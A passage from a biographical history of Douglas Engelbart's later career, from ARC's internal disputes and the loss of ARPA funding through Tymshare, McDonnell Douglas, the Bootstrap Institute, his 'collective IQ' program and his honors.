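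Watson returned to the subject on 26 October in a memo about the NIC. He complained that ARPA had given "little or no feedback or guidance" on what it wanted or was willing to pay. ARPA had no procedure for telling the NIC when a new site joined the network, though the NIC was supposed to keep the directory. Two or three other groups had begun to offer overlapping services.

He also blamed ARC, including himself. Its managers had valued the NIC for what it could contribute to their wider goals, and they had seen the network's needs "in NLS terms", which was sometimes a mistake. NLS lacked many of the details an information service needed. It was also the subject of the research, so it kept changing, and priorities changed with it from day to day.

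Elizabeth Feinler, who was taking charge of the NIC, replied the same day. She wrote that her colleagues treated the NIC as a "foster child" and its staff as "system hogs" who used up the computer's capacity. She wanted them to have equal standing, and argued that finding and sharing information across a network could be a research field of its own. But she said she believed in Engelbart's "dream of a knowledge workshop".

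Nine days later, in a memo called "Of Mice and Man", Wallace proposed his own theory that the laboratory was an experiment on its staff. He described fuzzy goals and "inept or indecisive management" as useful devices for keeping people in "creative frustration", which would maximize the chance of a breakthrough. Bardini and Friedewald read the memo as a renewal of faith in Engelbart's goal, but it is at least as easy to read it as a joke at Engelbart's expense.

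Engelbart responded to the conflict by committing further to service. In 1974 ARC opened the subscription service, which it called the Workshop Utility, mainly for government offices that connected over the ARPANET. Tymshare, a company in Cupertino that sold time on its computers, ran the machine under contract, and ARC supplied trainers and advisers. Engelbart admitted in his 1978 paper that this might look strange for a research institute, but he thought the hardest problems lay in how organizations adapt to such tools, and that he could study them only with people who used NLS in their everyday jobs. For the same reason, ARC gave up its own fast displays and worked through the slower remote connection that its customers had. This let the researchers share their users' experience, but it cannot have helped Engelbart keep programmers.

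### The end of ARPA's support

Bardini and Friedewald date the end of ARPA's funding to 1974. Engelbart wrote in 1978 that the agency had supported him continuously for twelve years from 1963, which would put the end in 1975. He was closer to the events, though his figure of twelve years may have been approximate. Air Force and Navy offices had also supported the work, but he told students in *Doug Engelbart's Colloquium at Stanford* that the research money had run out by the mid-1970s.

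Military research budgets were under pressure in these years, and in 1969 Congress required the Defense Department's research to relate directly to military needs. That may have made open-ended projects harder to defend, but it does not explain much by itself, since ARPA kept funding ARC for about five years afterward.

SRI International's explanation is more specific. ARPA eventually had to hand its inventions over to military users or drop them, and the agencies that tried NLS could not adapt it to their work or change their work to suit it. The system reflected ARC's own habits and changed often. The explanation comes from the institute that removed Engelbart, but Nielson admired him and later helped to nominate him for awards. It also agrees with what Watson wrote in 1973, before either man knew how things would end. Watson's complaint about ARPA's lack of direction is also fair, although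 a sponsor with firmer ideas might not have let Engelbart build the NIC around NLS.

### Losing the laboratory

In late 1975 Engelbart asked SRI to relax ARC's financial targets so he could develop ideas that had no sponsor. In effect he was asking the other laboratories in his division to subsidize him, and they agreed. Then the division had a poor year, and ARC did not get all of the money. The Utility brought in some income, but SRI's accounting system was not built for subscriptions, and managers were never sure whether ARC was covering its costs. By the end of 1976 ARC was down to about 15 professionals, plus a smaller group working for the NIC.

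According to SRI, management asked Engelbart to step down in late 1976. He recalled this as "a horrible jolt", about six weeks after his house had burned down. His managers said they wanted to get the laboratory going in the right direction. They gave control to Bertram Raphael, an artificial intelligence researcher. Engelbart said only that his successor saw the work very differently, and that within weeks people were leaving for PARC. SRI cites high turnover as one reason for his removal, so departures seem to have been both a cause and a result of it.

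SRI and Engelbart also differ on how the sale came about. SRI International says that management saw ARC's income falling, thought the software and services might be worth something, and decided to sell. Engelbart said that SRI was going to close everything down until he and his colleagues persuaded it to hold an auction. Tymshare, which was already running the Utility's computer, won the auction at a price Engelbart thought "was a steal".

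The dates given for the move range from 1976 to 1978, partly because they refer to different events. Engelbart lost the directorship in the autumn of 1976. SRI agreed to sell the commercial rights in 1977, and the laboratory moved to Tymshare at the start of 1978, according to Christina Engelbart. The introduction to Engelbart's conference paper dates his arrival at Tymshare to January 1977. That is probably a year too early, since he gave his time there as 1978 to 1984.

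SRI kept the NIC, which under Feinler went on issuing names and addresses for the ARPANET and then the internet. SRI held that role for 21 years. Tymshare offered to take anyone from ARC. More than twenty of the staff had no prospect of a job at PARC, and Engelbart was among those who joined Tymshare. He gathered that SRI had led the company to think he was "off the beam, not to be trusted".

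## Tymshare, McDonnell Douglas, the Bootstrap Institute and the honors: 1977 to 2013

Tymshare renamed NLS "Augment" and made it the main product of a new Office Automation Division. Customers reached it over the ARPANET or Tymshare's own network, Tymnet, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *About NLS / Augment*. Many were writers, scientists and programmers who exchanged findings with colleagues elsewhere.

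In his 1978 paper, Engelbart presented the work as office automation, meaning the planned use of integrated tools and methods to make office staff more productive. He was now selling his system under that label, although it did not suit him. Engelbart (1999) told an MIT audience in *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ and the Aerospace Industry* that the people who talked about office automation in the 1970s wanted to automate existing work and thought the real user was the secretary. He said that this view, together with artificial intelligence researchers' continuing expectation of machines that needed no skilled user, had pushed him "right off the research map".

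As a senior scientist at Tymshare, he was free to write conference papers about knowledge workers and about writing in Augment. But the company had moved his team from research to commercial development, and it cut the part of his program that dealt with people and organizations. This included a group of customers' employees he called "knowledge-work architects". Since the mid-1970s he had been bringing them together to try out new tools and working methods and compare results, which then shaped the next version of the system. Christina Engelbart writes that Tymshare ended this despite his efforts. By his account, the managers reasoned, "You don't get involved with the customer. They'll just want things." The worry was sensible for a company that had to pay programmers to meet each request, but Engelbart considered it research to find out what customers wanted once they had used the system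 for a while.

### Documents for an aircraft

McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft manufacturer, bought Tymshare in 1984. It had done well selling access to its computer-aided design systems and wanted a larger business in information services. Augment became a small division, and Engelbart kept his title. Because he was now "a cousin," as he put it, he could visit the company's designers and production staff without seeming like a salesman.

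They showed him a problem that suited his ideas better than office automation did. *Knowledge-Domain Interoperability and an Open Hyperdocument System* (Engelbart, 1990) illustrated it with the company's joint bid with Northrop to build a new Air Force fighter. McDonnell had two or three thousand people on the program, with about 6,000 suppliers in several tiers below them. Contracts passed down the tiers, but specifications, change orders and test records went back and forth throughout the work. For any part of any airplane, the manufacturer had to be able to find out later who had delivered it, when, and even who the shop foreman was at the time.

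Such a program could last 10 to 30 years, so people would need documents whose authors had left. The Defense Department was also about to require contractors to exchange documents in a standard electronic form. Many suppliers worked for several aircraft manufacturers and could not keep a separate system for each. Engelbart concluded that only industry-wide standards would work.

His proposal was an "open hyperdocument system", a term he and his colleagues coined at McDonnell Douglas in about 1985. A hyperdocument could contain text, drawings, tables or sound, with links to any item in the same document or another one. The system was open in that people could use it on any manufacturer's equipment. An engineer reading a comment in a status report could follow a link into the design system and see the right part highlighted at the right scale. Someone looking at the part could also see which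 documents referred to it, because the system would keep track of links in both directions. A library like ARC's Journal would keep the links working years later. People could also read the link addresses, so someone with only a printout could find the linked passage by hand or dictate a link over the telephone.

Augment could already do much of this. It also marked every paragraph and line of code with the time of the last change and the name of whoever made it. Programmers looking for a new bug could view only the lines changed in the past month, or only those changed by a particular person.

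Engelbart wrote that the proposal followed several years of study and some pilot trials, in one of which thousands of people used a prototype with many of the features he wanted. He had less evidence for what a full system would be worth. He asked people who knew large aerospace programs how much it might save the fighter program in a year. They looked at one another, so he suggested $300 million, and they said "At least," though nobody had calculated the figure.

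In 1990 Engelbart wrote that McDonnell Douglas was ready to start buying such a system. In 1999 he explained that the company had held back because its head of information systems saw that Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and IBM were offering nothing of the kind, and complained that "they don't even know what a link is". Engelbart did not blame him, since a single company would have taken a large risk by adopting a standard that its suppliers and computer vendors did not share. But vendors had no reason to build the system until customers asked for it, so Engelbart decided that large organizations would have to work out the requirements together and show vendors there was a market.

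The better-supported date for Engelbart's departure from McDonnell Douglas is 1989, though some biographies say he retired in 1986. The IEEE Computer Society's *Doug Engelbart* also says he retired, while his daughter writes that he left to find somewhere he could work with all kinds of organizations. Lemelson-MIT's *Doug Engelbart* says the company closed his laboratory in 1989. These accounts are compatible, but only Lemelson-MIT's suggests he had little choice.

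### An institute without a laboratory

Engelbart founded the Bootstrap Institute with his daughter Christina, who had joined his team as an intern in 1978 and later helped start a software company. *Learnings from a life's work* (Christina Engelbart, 2011) dates the founding to 1988, but her biography of her father and Engelbart himself give 1989. A third date, 1990, is when the institute became a corporation separate from Stanford University, according to the IEEE Computer Society. The work had begun at Stanford as the Bootstrap Project. The Kapor Family Foundation, Sun Microsystems and Apple paid for Engelbart's 1990 paper on the aerospace problem.

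The institute had no large sponsor like ARPA and no product like Augment to sell. Engelbart consulted, gave talks and ran seminars for managers. From 1992, Logitech, the largest manufacturer of computer mice, gave the institute space at its operational headquarters, and the staff worked together online using a Windows version of Augment. McDonnell Douglas eventually gave the software to the institute's sister organization, the Bootstrap Alliance.

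Government money came in small amounts for particular projects. *Boosting Collective IQ*, the course notes for a 1994 seminar, lists an ARPA project for military joint task forces among the Engelbarts' current activities (Engelbart and Engelbart, 1994). The project paid for a modern interface to Augment. By 1998 Engelbart was working with SRI again on government-funded, open-source software. In July 2000 Engelbart, Iverson and colleagues asked NASA Ames, where Engelbart had worked as a young engineer, to support the system he had proposed to the aerospace industry (*The Open Hyperdocument System*, 2000). They argued that key people at NASA were changing jobs ever faster and leaving too little information for their colleagues to continue their work. A National Science Foundation grant in 2005 paid for HyperScope, which reproduced some of Augment's ways of viewing and linking documents in a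 web browser.

The Bootstrap Alliance was a nonprofit that organizations could join. Christina Engelbart places its founding in the early 1990s, but her father, speaking much closer to the event, said in December 1998 that they had set it up a year and a half earlier. In early 2000 he taught a ten-session course at Stanford, "The Unfinished Revolution", which he hoped would recruit people to the cause.

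In October 2007 the institute moved from Logitech back to SRI, thirty years after SRI had agreed to sell Engelbart's system. The next month doctors diagnosed him with Alzheimer's disease. In 2008 Christina Engelbart took over as executive director, and the Alliance became the Doug Engelbart Institute. He remained its "founder emeritus" until he died on 2 July 2013.

### Improving how an organization improves

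Engelbart divided an organization's work into three kinds of activity. A was its everyday business, including hiring people and training them to do the work as it stood. B was any activity that improved A, and C was any activity that made the organization better at B. The same person could do more than one kind, for example by spending most of the day on A and then joining a committee on B.

At MIT in 1999, he used his audience as an example. They belonged to the Lean Aerospace Initiative, a consortium of aerospace manufacturers and government agencies. For a member company, designing and building aircraft was A, a project to make its production leaner was B, and sending people to the consortium to learn how to carry out such projects was C. He said companies would want to keep A and some of B from their competitors but could share the cost of C, because they all needed to know what new technology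 and methods were coming.

He also wanted the consortium to use advanced tools for its own work. It could record talks like his, let members attach comments to particular passages, and keep an up-to-date account of what they had learned. The members would get used to these methods and then use them in their own work. He called a group that worked this way a "networked improvement community". The members of the Bootstrap Alliance were to be such communities, and the Alliance would help them all get better at improving.

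Engelbart's purpose was to raise what he called, from 1994, "collective IQ". An organization with a high collective IQ would notice threats and opportunities early, plan well, marshal its resources quickly and learn from the results. He knew of no way to measure this. In the last session of his Stanford course, *An In Depth Look At "The Unfinished Revolution"*, Engelbart (2000) said it would be "terrific" to have ratings for teams, schools, companies and countries. Jeff Rulifson, his former lead programmer, who was by then at Sun, hoped, using illustrative numbers, that a group of twenty might have three times the capability of a group of ten, rather than the more usual one and a half times. Without a measure, a company could not tell whether its spending on C was doing any good.

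Some large organizations did join the Alliance. *More Thoughts from Cassandra*, a report on Engelbart's Turing Award lecture in the newsletter TidBITS (1998), listed Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, the Japanese telephone company NTT, the CIA and the National Science Foundation among the members. Joining committed them to very little. In *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*, a conversation from December 1998, Engelbart and Rulifson (1999) named some government agencies and professional groups as participants, but Rulifson said that companies found it hard to get a trial going internally. A Japanese chapter had just started a project to make large document collections easier to index and link, and was using the system to help develop it, which was at least bootstrapping on a small scale.

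A few months later Engelbart said that some of the organizations involved were becoming active and others were fairly passive. He had not found one that could tell from its accounts how much it spent on C. He wanted companies to compare that figure with their competitors', as they did with research budgets. The best example he and Rulifson could offer was still their old laboratory at SRI, where ARPA had funded the work and the staff had been improving their own tools.

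The tools Engelbart wanted were also hard to learn, and many people would have to use them. Officials at the Defense Department's research agency had told him that people had to be able to learn a crisis system in twenty minutes. He asked whether they would expect a Jeep driver to learn to fly an interceptor in fifteen minutes. The comparison works for a small team of specialists, but the aerospace system had to be usable at 6,000 companies. He proposed offering several interfaces to the same documents, from a simple one for occasional users to a demanding one for experts, as Augment had done for years. This would have let beginners use the system, but someone still had to persuade employers to train the experts.

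### Honors

Engelbart received his best-known honors within four years, in his seventies. The first was the $500,000 Lemelson-MIT Prize in 1997. Lemelson-MIT's prizewinner page lists the mouse, hypertext, windows and software for group work, and describes his career designing systems to help people manage an increasingly complex world together. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave him its Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for 1997. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, the award was for "an inspiring vision of the future of interactive computing" and for inventing key technologies to help bring it about.

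President Clinton presented him with the National Medal of Technology on 1 December 2000. The White House (2000) honored him for "creating the foundations of personal computing" and listed the mouse, hypertext links, text editing, online journals, shared-screen conferencing and remote collaboration. *The National Medal of Technology Recipients*, a government page on that year's winners, adds that he did more than anyone else to create the personal computing part of the computer revolution. This praise is odd because he preferred large shared machines, which was partly why his staff had left.

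His other honors included the ACM Software System Award in 1990, the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award in 1992, the Benjamin Franklin Medal in 1999, the British Computer Society's Lovelace Medal in 2001, and a fellowship of the Computer History Museum in 2005. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he shared the ACM award with Rulifson and Bill English.

The prize committees mostly rewarded inventions that other people had since built into products. In an essay published by the Doug Engelbart Institute, Engelbart called the mouse, windows, hypermedia and shared-screen conferencing "secondary derivatives" of his 1962 framework, and said he viewed the computer "merely as a supportive tool". The Lemelson-MIT page came closest to describing his purpose as he saw it, and the medal citation at least covered remote collaboration. None of the three mentioned training, new working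 methods or getting better at improvement, understandably, since there was little finished work in those areas to reward.

His reputation improved a good deal in the 1990s. Bardini and Friedewald write that until recently very few people outside computer science had heard of him. One of them met him early in the decade, in two offices at Logitech, and found a "bitter man", frustrated by the difficulty of getting his methods more widely used. They think the success of the World Wide Web rescued his reputation, because people could now recognize NLS as a forerunner. The timing of his honors fits their account, since computing societies gave him awards in 1990 and 1992 and the more public awards began in 1997. Haavind (1997) remarked in *A worthy prize winner*, an editorial in the trade magazine *Computer Design*, that most of the technical people he talked to still did not know who Engelbart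 was.

Engelbart welcomed the Web and called its page format a "beautiful way" to publish, but the Web provided only part of what he had asked for in 1990. An ordinary web link works in one direction and breaks if the page moves, and a reader can usually link only to places that an author has marked. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the Web's standards, put his requirements on its site as *Essential Elements of an Open Hyperdocument System* and called them a "handy measuring stick" for collaborative systems. Engelbart objected that vendors were doing most of the work on the new standards, and said the organizations that would use them should lead it. In 2011 his daughter was still asking for documents in which people could link to any item in any file and see who had last changed it.

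After the Turing lecture, the TidBITS reporter asked Engelbart whether he felt like Cassandra, whose prophecies were true but never believed. "Sometimes," he said. He was less sure of himself in front of his Stanford students in March 2000. "Why aren't I getting across?" he asked, and said he did not know. He suggested that he might need some magic of marketing, or that people's assumptions might still be too far from his. He said he would gladly join a group that examined whether his own view was distorted or other people were missing something inevitable.

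In the lecture slides *Doug Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution*, Karabeg (2014) reports that at the end of his life Engelbart felt people had understood and put into practice only 3.6 percent of his vision. The figure is secondhand, and Karabeg does not explain on the slide how Engelbart arrived at it.
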